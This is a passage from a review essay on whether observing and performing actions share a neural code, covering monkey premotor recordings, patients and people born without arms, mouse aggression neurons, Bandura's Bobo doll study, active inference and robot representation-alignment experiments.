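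This also limits what we can learn from the experiment about common coding. If animals plan actions by their effects, seeing a disc move left should share a code with the monkey's own plan to move a disc left. But the monkeys in this task only moved discs to the right. The experiment tested a stricter idea, that the observer's brain represents an action as though the observer were performing it in the actor's place. The results count strongly against that idea for most F5 mirror neurons, but leave open whether these neurons use a shared code for effects as the observer sees them.

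### A hand, a cylinder and two opposite conclusions

Albertini and colleagues asked whether it matters that the observed movement is an action. They recorded from areas F2 and F6, on the upper and inner parts of the premotor cortex, and compared watching a hand with watching a cylinder slide along the path the experimenter's arm had taken. Activity while watching the hand resembled activity while watching the cylinder more than it resembled activity while grasping. About two-thirds of the units showed no significant difference in firing between the hand and the cylinder.

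The comparison with trials in which the monkey watched the experimenter sit still is even stronger evidence against a shared code in these areas. The researchers took the two dimensions that captured the most variation in neural activity during the monkey's own grasp, and measured how closely activity in the other conditions followed them. Activity did not follow them significantly more closely when the monkey watched a grasp than when it watched the experimenter sit still.

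Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020), in *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, reached a conclusion more favourable to a shared code in F5. They recorded 115 neurons there and 187 in M1, the primary motor cortex, which provides the main drive to the spinal cord. On each trial a monkey grasped an object, watched an experimenter grasp it, or held still. The three trial types came in an unpredictable order, and the monkey learned the type of each trial only at the go signal.

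They found three dimensions that captured over 90 per cent of the variation in activity during the monkey's own grasp, and measured how much of the variation during observation fell along the same dimensions. In F5 the overlap exceeded chance for both grips tested (p = 0.006 and p = 0.0007). In M1 it did not exceed chance for either grip, and activity during observation looked more like activity when the monkey held still. They concluded that F5 keeps a similar representation of a grasp whoever performs it, while M1 mainly distinguishes moving from not moving.

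"Similar" here means more similar than in M1. Even in F5, the dimensions fitted to execution captured less than a fifth of the variation during observation. The researchers also fitted dimensions to observation activity after the go signal and measured how well F5 activity during execution aligned with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alignment was 0.02 for one grip and 0.09 for the other, neither distinguishable from chance.

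### Can the methods explain the disagreement?

Albertini and colleagues point out that in the studies that found more overlap, the experimenter's target was closer to the monkey and the monkey could look around freely. Their own monkeys had to keep their eyes on a fixed point while the experimenter acted beyond their reach. Distance and gaze both affect how premotor neurons respond to observed actions. Albertini and colleagues doubt that brain area explains much of the difference, because the part of F2 they recorded from has properties very like those of F5.

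Studies also differ in which neurons they include. Gallese and colleagues classed 17 per cent of their F5 neurons as mirror neurons, whereas Pomper and colleagues classed 74 per cent, because they counted any neuron whose firing changed reliably, up or down, during both execution and observation. Albertini and colleagues included any unit that responded to the moving hand or cylinder, even if it did not respond when the monkey acted, which would tend to lower the overlap between observation and execution.

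The strictly congruent cells reported in 1996 made up 5.5 per cent of all F5 neurons. In Pomper's experiment, neurons with at least one moment of shared code made up between 13 and 16 per cent of all F5 neurons on the two tests that beat chance. A looser definition could have diluted a small group of truly congruent cells, but the newer work found no shortage of neurons that match some of the time. With closer measurement, it did not find the large, broadly congruent majority.

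The studies also largely agree that the amount of sharing depends on timing. Jerjian and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between execution and observation before the go signal, when the monkey couldn't yet tell the two kinds of trial apart. The correlations dropped as the reach began and recovered while the hand held the object. In Pomper's recordings, brief moments of shared coding were also most common after the hand had reached the disc. Studies that focus on the early reach will therefore find less sharing than those that focus on the hold.

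This may be partly because the movements themselves become more alike. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, tracked the fingers and wrists of monkeys and experimenters as they grasped four objects. A decoder fitted to one species' hand movements could identify the other's grasp only from about halfway through the movement, and the neural codes began to match at about the same time. Differences in movement can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correlations in Jerjian's recordings started to fall before anyone had moved.

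### A shared timetable

Studies also differ in what kind of similarity they measure. In *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, Zhao and Schieber (2025) separate the part of neural activity that is the same for every object from the part that differs between objects. For example, a population of neurons might fire faster as a monkey's hand approaches any object and slow down once it arrives. If the same rise and fall happens when the monkey watches a reach, execution and observation will look alike, even if the neurons represent each grasp differently in the two conditions.

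Jerjian and colleagues fitted their dimensions to one grip at a time, so some of the overlap they found could reflect the shared timing of events. The cylinder in Albertini's experiment also followed the same sequence of events as the hand, which may be why the two produced such similar activity. But shared timing doesn't explain everything, because the monkey's own grasps followed that sequence too and produced very different activity.

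To exclude activity that only tracks the timing of a trial, Zhao and Schieber compared only the differences in activity between objects. Three monkeys turned a sphere, pushed a button or pulled one of two cylinders, and then watched an experimenter do the same. At each millisecond, the average activity for the four objects gives four points in a space with one dimension per neuron, and any four points fit inside a three-dimensional space. They measured the angles between the three-dimensional spaces for execution and observation. In two monkeys, these angles were nearly as large as those between randomly chosen spaces. The third monkey's spaces overlapped somewhat, perhaps because its electrodes happened to be near more congruent neurons.

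Jiang, Saggar and colleagues (2020) had reported more overlap than this in *Structure in Neural Activity during Observed and Executed Movements Is Shared*, though across the population and not in single neurons. This can happen if each neuron carries a weak signal that means the same thing in both conditions and a stronger one that doesn't. The codes would look unrelated in individual neurons, but a weighted sum over many neurons could cancel the stronger signals and leave the weak one. Zhao and Schieber note that studies of reaching tend to find activity that lies partly in shared dimensions and partly in dimensions used only for doing or only for watching. They suggest that activity during hand movements is more complicated because the hand and wrist can move in many more ways than the shoulder and elbow.

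### Codes that match after translation

Zhao and Schieber aligned the two sets of activity even where the dimensions differed. They used canonical correlation analysis, which transforms each set of recordings so that the two correlate as strongly as possible. At the start of the final hold, the correlations along the three resulting dimensions were 0.73, 0.54 and 0.39. The researchers take this as a sign that the four movements relate to one another similarly in both conditions. For example, after the transformation the sphere was closest to one of the cylinders and farthest from the button, both when the monkey acted and when it watched.

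I would expect such a match with only four objects, whatever the neurons were doing.

Once each set of averages is centred on zero, a linear transformation can map any four points in three dimensions exactly onto any other four, provided that neither set lies in a plane. The correlations therefore fall below 1 mostly because of variability between trials. The study's controls fit this reading. After alignment, two random samples of observation trials correlated at only 0.65 on the first dimension, compared with 0.73 for observation and execution.

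Two different codes can also match after a suitable transformation. In the earlier toy system, performing an action swapped the first two coordinates. A decoder fitted to observation got every performed action wrong, but canonical correlation analysis would undo the swap and give a perfect match. Because that match depends on a transformation, it is compatible with separate coding.

Cross-decoding without any transformation is a harder test, and Chatzimichail and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that it can work in premotor neurons. They analysed 240 mirror neurons from the upper and lower premotor cortex. Decoders fitted to activity during execution identified observed grasps better than chance from the middle of the movement to the end of the hold, and decoders fitted to activity during observation did the same for executed grasps. The result held in each monkey and each area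 separately.

The success depended on 67 neurons that ranked the four grasps in a similar order in both conditions. Random sets of 67 other mirror neurons supported no cross-decoding until the researchers applied canonical correlation analysis, and then only weakly. Neurons chosen because they rank the grasps alike are bound to help a decoder carry over between conditions, so this contrast is not the independent check on the congruence measure that the researchers present it as. The result for all 240 neurons is more informative, because if their preferences in the two conditions were unrelated, the agreeing and disagreeing neurons would tend to cancel out.

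Each object in this experiment went with a single grasp, so the neurons might have represented the object instead of the movement. Pomper's experiment ruled that out by using identical discs. Here, the timing is also some evidence against it. While the monkey watched, the decoder could distinguish the grasps only once the experimenter's hand was moving, not when the object first appeared.

The sharing was also asymmetric. Chatzimichail and colleagues fitted a model that predicted the experimenter's hand movements from the monkey's neural activity during observation. The same model, unchanged, predicted the monkey's own hand movements from activity during execution well enough to identify the grasp. A model fitted to execution did not work for observation. This would be expected if neural activity during execution includes most of what is present during observation plus something extra, because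 a model fitted to execution can come to rely on the extra activity.

### How much is shared?

The measurements in the F5 and premotor studies agree more closely than the conclusions do. In each row of the table, the researchers fitted a decoder or a set of dimensions to execution data, then applied it to both execution and observation.

| Study | Measure | Execution | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
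| Pomper and colleagues | Best decoding accuracy (chance is 33%) | 100% | 50–60% |
| Jerjian and colleagues, F5 only | Variation captured by three dimensions | over 90% | under 20% |
| Chatzimichail and colleagues | Variation captured by ten dimensions | 65.4% | 32.5% |

The rows use different measures, so their percentages aren't comparable. But in every row the overlap is greater than chance and far from complete. Researchers can therefore use much the same data to conclude that some code is shared or that observation doesn't use the execution code, depending on which question they ask. Whether observation uses the execution code is the relevant question for the claim that a brain must represent observed actions in the form it uses to perform them. Most of what these populations represent about an observed action is in some other form.

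The overlap that exists could still matter, because another brain area could in principle use it. Recordings alone can't show whether any area does, or whether the monkey needs this activity to understand what it sees.

How much of the code is shared may also depend on the brain region. *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions* compares how single neurons in human volunteers respond to intended and observed actions. Individual neurons in motor cortex responded strongly to intended actions but showed no mirror-like preferences during passive watching, and activity across the population showed only a weak resemblance between the two. In the superior parietal lobule, a region towards the top and back of the brain, most of the neurons that distinguished between actions had the same preferences for intended and observed ones. However, the response there to observed actions was suppressed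 when the actions were irrelevant to the volunteer's task.

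## Can recognising an action come apart from doing it?

Researchers can test whether observers need motor activity to understand an action by looking for people who recognise actions they cannot perform. The opposite case, in which a brain represents an action without carrying it out, matters just as much for harmful conduct.

### The motor theory of understanding

After the discovery of mirror neurons, Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed that people understand actions by direct matching. On this account, when an observer watches a hand turn a key, their brain first translates the sight into the motor commands they would use to do the same. Because the observer already knows what those commands achieve, they know what the other person is doing. Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) quote a strong version of the claim from 2001, in which an observer understands an action when the sight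 of it makes their own motor system "resonate".

On the rival, visual account, the brain compares the postures and movements it sees with stored descriptions of familiar actions. It can then retrieve the recognised action's name, its purpose and the motor commands for performing it. Both accounts therefore predict motor activity in an observer. Their predictions differ when the observer has no motor commands to retrieve.

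The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok set out the best-known case against the motor theory in 2009. He argued that nobody had tested whether monkeys need their mirror neurons to understand actions, and he pointed to people with brain damage who can no longer produce certain words or gestures but still understand them. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* makes the related objection that the reasoning is circular if researchers use mirror activity both as the sign that a monkey has understood an action and as evidence of how it came to understand. They need a separate measure of understanding.

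### Patients who lose the ability to act

People with apraxia lose the ability to perform familiar actions, such as using a comb, although their strength and basic sensation are intact. Many also have trouble recognising actions in pictures or mime, which supporters of the motor theory have called a "compelling argument" for mirror neurons. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, are not convinced, because the damage in these patients usually extends beyond the motor system. Most of them also have problems with attention, planning or spatial vision, any of which could make an action harder to recognise.

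Other patients perform actions badly but recognise them normally. Researchers followed one of them, J.R., for three years while a disease shrank the motor and premotor cortex and several connected areas on both sides of the brain. J.R. found it increasingly hard to perform actions, but still recognised them as accurately and quickly as healthy people.

A normal score from one patient doesn't rule out a large deficit. The usual test for comparing a single patient with a control group has only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a deficit of two standard deviations, which would put an otherwise average person below about 98 per cent of healthy people. When researchers pool many lesion studies, they find that damage to premotor and parietal areas goes with poorer recognition, as does damage to temporal areas involved in vision. J.R.'s results are compatible with this if the motor system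 helps with recognition but isn't necessary for it.

### People born without arms

Studies of people born without arms avoid some of these problems, because the participants have no brain damage and never learned the movements. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people with absent or severely shortened arms in eight experiments. Despite some variability, the five participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people.

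One of the results also undermined earlier evidence for the motor theory. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position, but not when the arm would have to bend awkwardly to get there. Researchers had taken this as a sign that observers simulate the movement in their own motor system. The participants without arms showed the same bias, so it can arise without such simulation. *Typical predictive eye movements during action observation without effector-specific motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2017) reported a similar result for the eye movements people make as they anticipate an action.

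The 2023 study added three participants, for a total of eight, and compared them with 27 controls. In one task, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing a guitar. Participants saw each mime in 14 clips of increasing length, starting at a third of a second, and guessed the action after each clip. The score was the number of the clip at which they settled on the right answer.

In another task, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots, mainly at the joints. Of the 40 films, 20 showed arm actions, such as fishing, and 20 showed actions that people can recognise from the rest of the body, such as walking backwards. Participants also saw ordinary videos of the same 20 arm actions. The table gives medians for the first three rows and means for the last.

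| Task | Born without arms | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Clip at which they recognised a mimed arm action (lower is better) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions recognised from dots, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions recognised from dots, out of 20 | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions recognised from ordinary video, out of 20 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Both groups recognised the mimes from about a second of film or less. The data were six times more likely if the people without arms were at least as good as the controls than if they were worse. But this group had a specific difficulty with arm actions shown as dots (p = 0.008 for the difference between the groups' patterns). The dot scores in the table leave out one participant, who also had no legs and did worse than the controls on both kinds of action.

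This led Vannuscorps and Caramazza to revise their view. In 2016 they had emphasised two participants who, relative to the controls, did slightly better on arm actions than on other actions. They had concluded that the visual system could recognise actions without motor simulation even when the image was very poor. When they reanalysed those scores, they found that about 30 per cent of the general population would show a larger advantage for arm actions than these two did. The two participants could therefore have had a natural advantage that would have been larger still if they had had arms.

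One proposal is that people use their motor systems when visual recognition fails. An observer who can't immediately identify a movement might silently imitate it to keep it in memory for longer, much as people repeat a phone number to themselves. The imitation might also remind the observer of an action they know how to perform. Similarly, some people who can no longer recognise letters by sight after brain damage can identify a letter by tracing its shape.

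### How much do these studies rule out?

Some of the participants described as "born without arms" had hands. One had typical hands attached close to the shoulders, and two others had hands with some fingers missing. These three might have been able to simulate some of the finger movements they saw. The result for mimed actions does not depend on them, though, because all five original participants did as well as the controls, and two of the five had no hands.

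Participants might also have recognised hand actions by simulating them with another part of the body, such as a foot. When people without arms watch a hand action, brain areas that control their feet and mouth become active. Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that this activity must come after recognition, because the brain has to identify a movement as a grasp before it can find the corresponding foot movement.

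Heyes's associative account weakens that reply, because it allows people to learn links between movements that don't match. Someone who lifts a cup with a foot while others at the table lift theirs by hand could learn to link the sight of a hand to a movement of the foot. The studies therefore show that, contrary to direct matching, observers don't need to simulate a movement with the same body part, but the studies don't rule out every role for the motor system.

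Another possibility is that people who grow up without arms develop unusually good visual recognition to compensate. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* acknowledges the same possibility for people born with facial paralysis, some of whom recognise expressions as well as anyone else. If so, the results would not show how recognition works in most brains, but they would still refute the claim that it requires motor simulation.

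Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found a deficit in a different task. When people judged whether a pictured hand was a left or a right one, those born with only one hand made more errors than amputees or people with two hands. The title attributes this to motor control. But people born without a hand have neither moved that hand nor seen it from the owner's viewpoint, whereas amputees once did both, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of experience matters.

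### Understanding "from the inside"

In reply to the evidence from patients and people without arms, Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia accept that people can recognise actions by sight alone, but argue that motor representation gives the observer an immediate understanding "from the inside". *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons*, a survey of research from 1996 to 2024, still uses the phrase.

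The argument depends on what "understanding from the inside" allows a person to do. If it only means having an active motor representation of what one sees, the claim is true by definition and can't be tested. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* raises this objection to the revised theory. If it means that the observer can make better judgements, researchers can test it. The 2016 study tested two plausible candidates, inferring an actor's state of mind from their movements and predicting how the action will end, and people without arms did both as well as the controls.

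A direct test would change the motor representation and measure understanding separately. For example, a monkey might watch an experimenter reach behind a screen with a grip that suits either a grape or an apple, then look towards a picture of the food it expects to see. In other trials, a coloured light would indicate the food instead. If temporarily silencing the mirror neurons in F5 impaired the monkey's choices after the grip but not after the light, those neurons would contribute to its understanding of the action. The monkey would respond by looking because silencing F5 might affect its hand movements.

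*Learning to understand others' actions* points out that mirror neurons could contribute to understanding even if they develop through ordinary associative learning, an origin that some critics have argued makes such a role unlikely. Heyes and Catmur concluded in a 2022 review of the field that brain areas with mirror neurons help people process simple features of an action, such as the type of grip, but not infer intentions. They found better evidence that these areas help people copy movements. This fits the results from people without arms, who had difficulty only when there was little to see apart from the movement.

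### How a brain can represent an action without performing it

A football fan can watch a penalty kick without kicking, even though seeing a movement tends to prime the viewer to make it. The primed activity may be too weak to move the leg, or a gating mechanism may block it.

In *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009) looked for signs of a gate among the neurons that send signals from F5 down towards the spinal cord. They identified these neurons by stimulating the nerve tract lower down and checking that an impulse travelled back up to the cell. They recorded 64 of them in two macaques. While the monkeys watched an experimenter pick up food between finger and thumb, 14 of the neurons fired faster and 17 slowed down or stopped. But when the monkeys picked up food themselves, 14 of those 17 fired faster.

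A simple example shows how the two kinds of neuron could keep the hand still while the monkey watches. Suppose the hand moves only when the summed firing of two neurons rises by at least 15 spikes a second. When the monkey acts, each neuron adds 10, and the total of 20 moves the hand. When the monkey watches, the first neuron still adds 10 but the second drops by 10, so their summed firing doesn't change and the hand stays still. The second neuron works as both a gate and a self-tag, because its firing rises when the monkey acts and falls when it watches.

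Kraskov and colleagues present the gate as speculation. They found mirror activity even while nine of the monkey's arm and hand muscles were inactive, so the activity wasn't a by-product of small movements. But F5 provides only about 4 per cent of the frontal lobe's output to the spinal cord, and its effect on the finger muscles is weak. Many of the neurons also slowed when the experimenter mimed the grip without food or reached into an opaque bowl, so Kraskov and colleagues think the gate would hold back hand movements in general, not just imitation of the movement the monkey sees. They suggest testing whether the same neurons slow in other tasks where a monkey must withhold a movement.

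In the 1980s the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who copied an examiner's gestures without being asked. We would expect this if watching an action primes the same movement and intact frontal lobes normally suppress it. But a patient might also copy the gestures because they misjudge what the examiner wants, so the behaviour alone doesn't prove that damage has released a primed movement.

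### Neurons for fighting and for watching fights

We can infer little about shared cause from the evidence so far, because Kraskov and colleagues recorded neurons without changing their activity. A group at Stanford University changed the activity of neurons in mice and looked at aggression, which is closer to harmful conduct. They studied a part of the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, that is known to control aggression in male mice.

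*Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers put a male mouse into another male's cage. The resident attacked it while a third mouse watched through a transparent divider. Nearly the same set of neurons was active in mice that fought and mice that watched. In the watching mice, the neurons fired only when the mouse faced the fight, and they stopped responding when the researchers turned off the lights. They didn't respond when a mouse watched others sniff, groom or run on a wheel.

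The neurons also responded in mice that had never fought or seen a fight. The associative account of mirror neurons has trouble explaining this, since those mice had no chance to learn to associate seeing a fight with fighting. An inherited link is more plausible here than for finger movements. Smell activated the neurons in fighting mice, while sight activated them in witnesses.

Yang, Bayless and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression*, genetically tagged the neurons that were active while a mouse watched a fight, so that they could control them later. When they silenced these cells, mice made about a third as many attacks and threatening displays against a male intruder. When they activated the cells, mice attacked male intruders three times as often as usual and also attacked females, which they would normally try to mate with. According to Careaga, in *Mouse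 Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight*, silencing the cells did not affect mating, so it had not simply made the mice inactive or uninterested in others.

This is much stronger evidence than co-activation, because cells that the researchers picked out by their response to watching a fight turned out to help cause fighting. But Yang and colleagues changed the cells' activity only while a mouse was facing another mouse. To fully establish a shared cause, they would need to show that altering the cells' response to watching a fight changes how the witness behaves. They also didn't test whether mice with silenced cells could still recognise a fight, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cells are necessary for understanding aggression.

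It is also unclear what the cells represent. They might represent attacking, regardless of who does it, or how aggressive the situation is. Cells that represent how aggressive the situation is could be active both when an animal watches a fight and when it fights, without representing how to attack. The indiscriminate attacks on females fit the idea that the cells produce a general aggressive state.

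Vinograd and colleagues provide some support for this interpretation. They study a pattern of activity called a line attractor, in which a group of neurons can settle at any point along a line. In the simplest case, if s is the group's position along the line and u is its distance from it, then

ds/dt = input

du/dt = −u/τ

A brief input moves the group to a new value of s, where it stays after the input ends. A push away from the line fades over a time set by τ. The group can therefore store a lasting quantity that varies in strength, such as how aggressive an animal is. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues found in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024) that neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus behave this way while a mouse watches a fight. Briefly stimulating the cells that contribute to the line moved the group along it, and the change persisted.

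The experiments showed that stimulation causes lasting changes in neural activity, but not that those changes make a witness more likely to fight. If the position along the line does measure an aggressive state, fighting and watching would share a representation of that state's intensity, but not necessarily a full representation of how to attack.

According to PsyPost's *Scientists identify neural pathway underlying contagious aggression*, other researchers found that mice became more aggressive after briefly watching another mouse attack just once, but only if they already knew the attacker. Watching an attack therefore doesn't always make an animal more likely to fight.

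### When activating the neurons isn't enough

Even direct activation of these neurons does not always produce an attack. In *Social Control of Hypothalamus-Mediated Male Aggression*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2017) had earlier studied the wider group of cells to which the mirror neurons belong. They used a virus to give the cells an artificial receptor, so that an injected drug would make them fire. After the drug, males that lived alone attacked intruders in their own cages more often. They did so even without testosterone, or with one of their two main systems for detecting other animals' scents disabled.

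The researchers then put the treated males into another male's cage. Twelve of the 14 that had lived alone attacked the resident, but only 5 of the 21 that had lived with other males did. The drug seemed to work equally well in both groups, since a chemical marker of recent activity appeared in about 44 per cent of the targeted neurons in each. The marker could not rule out that the drug activated different subsets of those neurons in the two groups.

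The males that had lived together could still attack. After the drug, they attacked intruders in their home cage and unfamiliar males in a clean cage. Even in another male's cage, 13 of 21 fought back once the resident attacked them, compared with 1 of 19 that had received salt water instead. The combination of having lived in a group and being on another male's territory seems to have stopped them from starting a fight.

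Scent appears to be part of this gate. When Yang and colleagues genetically disabled scent detection in males that had lived together, activating the neurons did make them attack a resident. The smell of the resident or his territory therefore seems to block the effect of the active neurons, although smell helps to trigger aggression in other males.

The drug's effect also depended on the target. Males that lived alone showed no aggression after the drug when nothing new was in the cage. They rattled their tails at a mirror, and less often at its non-reflective back, but attacked only when they met another animal. If the neurons had been activated only in an empty cage, they would have appeared to have no role in fighting.

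### What children learned and what they did

In an experiment published in 1965, the psychologist Albert Bandura separated learning a behaviour from performing it. Sixty-six nursery-school children watched a film of an adult attacking Bobo, an inflatable doll, by hitting it with a mallet and throwing balls at it, among other things. One group then saw the adult rewarded, another saw the adult punished, and a third saw no consequences. Afterwards the children could play freely with a similar doll.

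According to UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, children who had seen the adult punished copied fewer of the attacks than children in the other two groups. When Bandura then offered all the children stickers and juice for each of the adult's actions they could reproduce, the difference between the groups disappeared. The children who had seen the punishment had learned the attacks just as well, but were less inclined to perform them.

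In 1941, Neal Miller and John Dollard proposed that people learn to imitate only by copying a behaviour and being rewarded for it. The children in Bandura's experiment contradicted this theory because they learned the actions before they received any reward. The rewards affected whether they showed what they had learned.

The Bobo doll experiment is limited as a study of harm, because the doll is a toy made for hitting and the second part asked children to demonstrate what they had seen, which isn't the same as wanting to hurt someone. But a researcher who stopped after the free play would have underestimated what one group of children could do. Similarly, counting only a language model's refusals may lead a researcher to underestimate what it can produce.

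Bandura's result can be reconciled with the associative account, on which watching alone builds no link between seeing a movement and making it. The children could reproduce what they had only watched, but they could already swing an object and throw a ball before they saw the film. They learned from the film which familiar movements to combine and what to direct them at. For an observer who already has the component skills, learning about a new kind of attack may be most of what is needed to carry it out.

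## Does learning to predict force an artificial system to use one code?

Every animal that watches others also has to move its own body, so it is hard to tell whether its brain represents actions as it does because prediction requires it or because movement does. Artificial systems allow a cleaner comparison, since a designer decides what they observe, what they predict and whether they can act. Still, the best reasons to expect a single code for predicting and acting come from two theories about brains.

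### One model for moving and watching

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and collaborators developed active inference, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. If a cup is further to the left than predicted, the brain can correct the prediction, which is perception. It can also change the input. If the brain predicts the feeling of a bent elbow while the arm is straight, reflexes bend the elbow until the feeling matches the prediction, so the brain needs no separate motor command. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, points out that this account fills a gap in ideomotor theories, which propose a common code for perception and action without explaining how the code moves the body.

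The same model can also explain what other people do. When someone sees a friend bend an elbow, their brain explains the sight with the cause it uses for its own elbow, and that cause predicts both how the movement looks and how it feels. But then people ought to copy everything they see. *Reflections on agranular architecture* explains why they don't in terms of precision, which is the weight the brain gives to an error. In a simplified form,

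drive to move = precision × (predicted feeling − actual feeling)

If the brain predicts that the elbow is bent by 90 degrees and it is actually bent by 30, the error is 60 degrees. During action, the precision of signals from the muscles and joints is high, and the arm moves. During observation, that precision falls close to zero, so the brain can represent the same prediction without moving the arm.

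Simulations of handwriting show that a system can use the same representations to write and to recognise another agent's writing, with only the precision having to change. *An active inference model of hierarchical action understanding, learning and imitation* (Proietti, Pezzulo and Tessari, 2023) describes a simulated tennis learner who watches a teacher's shots and uses one repertoire to understand and imitate them. But researchers gave these simulated agents a single model from the start, so the results can't show that a predictor needs one. Active inference also doesn't settle where a brain's shared model comes from, and the source could be associative learning.

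The active inference account of movement is also open to dispute. On this account, to bend a straight arm, the brain has to predict that the arm is already bent, and keep predicting it despite contrary evidence from the senses. The mismatch has to drive the reflexes without correcting the prediction, which is why Wiese writes of "systematic misrepresentations". Vance's *Action Prevents Error* raises several problems for active inference and offers an alternative on which action prevents errors instead of cancelling them after they arise. Vance still works within the view that minds aim to minimise prediction error. One can therefore accept that the brain works entirely by prediction and still doubt that its predictions also serve as motor commands.

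### Predicting what someone will say by preparing to say it

Pickering and Garrod (2013), in *An integrated theory of language production and comprehension*, make a similar case for conversation. In one example, a man admits that he has burnt the kitchen ceiling. His friend starts to ask, "But have you", and he finishes the question for her ("burned myself?") before answering it. To do this so quickly, he must have predicted where her sentence was going.

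They propose that listeners predict by covert imitation. The listener works out what the speaker intends and which command he would use to say the next part himself. He then sends a copy of that command to a forward model, which quickly predicts roughly what the act will be like. People watching a movement do the same. Someone who sees an arm come up might run forward models for a handshake and for a punch, then settle on the punch when the hand starts to clench.

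Several findings fit this proposal. People name a picture of a dog faster if they hear "dot" at the right moment, and listeners' tongue and lip muscles become active when they hear speech. People also predict the path of a dart better from a video of their own throw than from a video of someone else's. The dart result supports the proposal most strongly, because it suggests that how a person throws affects how well they predict.

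Some details of the theory weaken its support for a single code. Pickering and Garrod describe the forward model as distinct from the machinery that carries out the act. They argue that running the full machinery would be too slow, because the prediction would often arrive after the event. The listener instead runs a model of production, which could be simplified or wrong in ways that production itself is not. The observer also has to adjust for differences between bodies, for example by simulating a smaller force if her own body is lighter than the other person's.

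They also accept that people can predict one another without any of this, through what they call the association route. A person who has often seen others wave can predict how a wave will continue, just as they can predict how a dropped ball will fall. The theory therefore implies that people often predict by production, but not that they must.

Predicting a word also doesn't make a person say it. A commentary published with the article reports an experiment on when people complete somebody else's unfinished sentence. Predictability was neither necessary nor sufficient for them to complete it. When the ending was extremely predictable, people didn't supply it, and replied as though the speaker had already said it.

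Speaking and understanding may also share a model of the conversation partner, which is not a code for the act. Wu and Cai (2026) propose this in *A model of rational interlocutors*, and they suggest that the same belief about the partner pushes speaking and understanding in opposite directions. Listeners who hear "the mother gave the candle the daughter" in a foreign accent are more likely to assume that the speaker left out a "to". They rely less on the speaker's words and more on what the speaker probably meant. But when people talk to a learner, they put more effort into their own words, for example by using a full description where a pronoun would do for a native speaker. If Wu and Cai are right, a belief about the partner's fluency affects both speaking and understanding, but we couldn't work out its effect on one from its effect on the other.

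### Predictors that never act

In 2018 researchers at DeepMind trained a network to predict the next moves of simple software agents by observing them as they moved around small grids towards coloured objects. The network did not control an agent itself. From a few of an agent's earlier moves, it could infer which objects that agent preferred.

This network had no execution code for its observation code to match. This refutes the claim that any system that predicts behaviour must represent it in the form it uses to act. The network is a clearer counterexample than the earlier birdwatcher, because it had no movements of its own to use in making predictions.

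An engineer could easily make the network act, though. Its predictions included a probability for each move the observed agent might make, such as one step up or one step left. If the engineer placed a new agent on the grid and had it make whichever move the network gave the highest probability, the new agent would behave much like the observed one, without any change to the network's weights. The network had already learned most of what it needed to act, and lacked only a connection between its predictions and an agent's moves.

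This works because the predictions are in the same format as the actions. A network that predicted the next video frame would be harder to convert, because a picture of an arm in its next position doesn't specify the motor commands that would move it there.

### Robots and the correspondence problem

A robot that learns by watching people faces this difficulty, which roboticists call the correspondence problem. Its cameras record a soft hand with five fingers, but its motors control a rigid arm that may end in a two-pronged gripper. The robot has to work out which of its own movements corresponds to what it saw, and sometimes none does.

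Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, studied two separately trained networks, one that recognised actions in video and one that controlled a simulated robot arm. They froze both networks and fitted a linear transformation to each to map its representations into a common space. Given one network's representation of an action, they could then pick out the other network's representation of the same action more than 60 per cent of the time.

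They treat this as a sign that the two networks had spontaneously converged. But a match that appears only after translation is compatible with two codes, as it was with the transformed recordings from monkeys. It shows that both networks had picked up some of the same distinctions between actions, which they would need for their tasks.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the networks together and added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each action, the extra loss is roughly

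−log [ exp(m/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where m is the similarity between the video network's representation and the matching one from the robot network, the sum runs over the similarities s to all the candidates, including the match, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. Suppose there are only two candidates. If the match has a similarity of 0.9 and the other candidate 0.5, the loss is about 0.02. If both have a similarity of 0.5, it rises to 0.69. Training therefore pulls matching representations together and pushes others apart.

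Across 18 tasks, recognition improved from 71.6 to 74.9 per cent and the robot's success rate from 85.3 to 88.8 per cent. Sorting shapes improved most, from 49 to 67 per cent. The robot got worse at two tasks, screwing in a light bulb and sliding a block, by 4 percentage points each, or about one of the 25 test scenes per task.

The results also depended on how Zhu and colleagues defined a match. In the main experiment, the two representations had to share an instruction, such as "open the top drawer". When they kept τ the same but counted opening the top drawer and opening the bottom drawer as the same action, recognition fell back to 71.6 per cent and the robot's success rate to 85.7 per cent. With τ lowered to 0.02, the looser matching gave 73.6 and 86.9 per cent, so it could still help, but less than matching by instruction did in the main experiment.

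The question is whether a shared code is necessary, so the scores without the extra loss matter more than the gains from adding it. Two networks with no shared training already recognised most of the actions and performed most of the tasks. The experiment also avoided the hardest part of the correspondence problem, because the videos showed a simulated robot, not a person, performing the tasks.

### Learning from human hands

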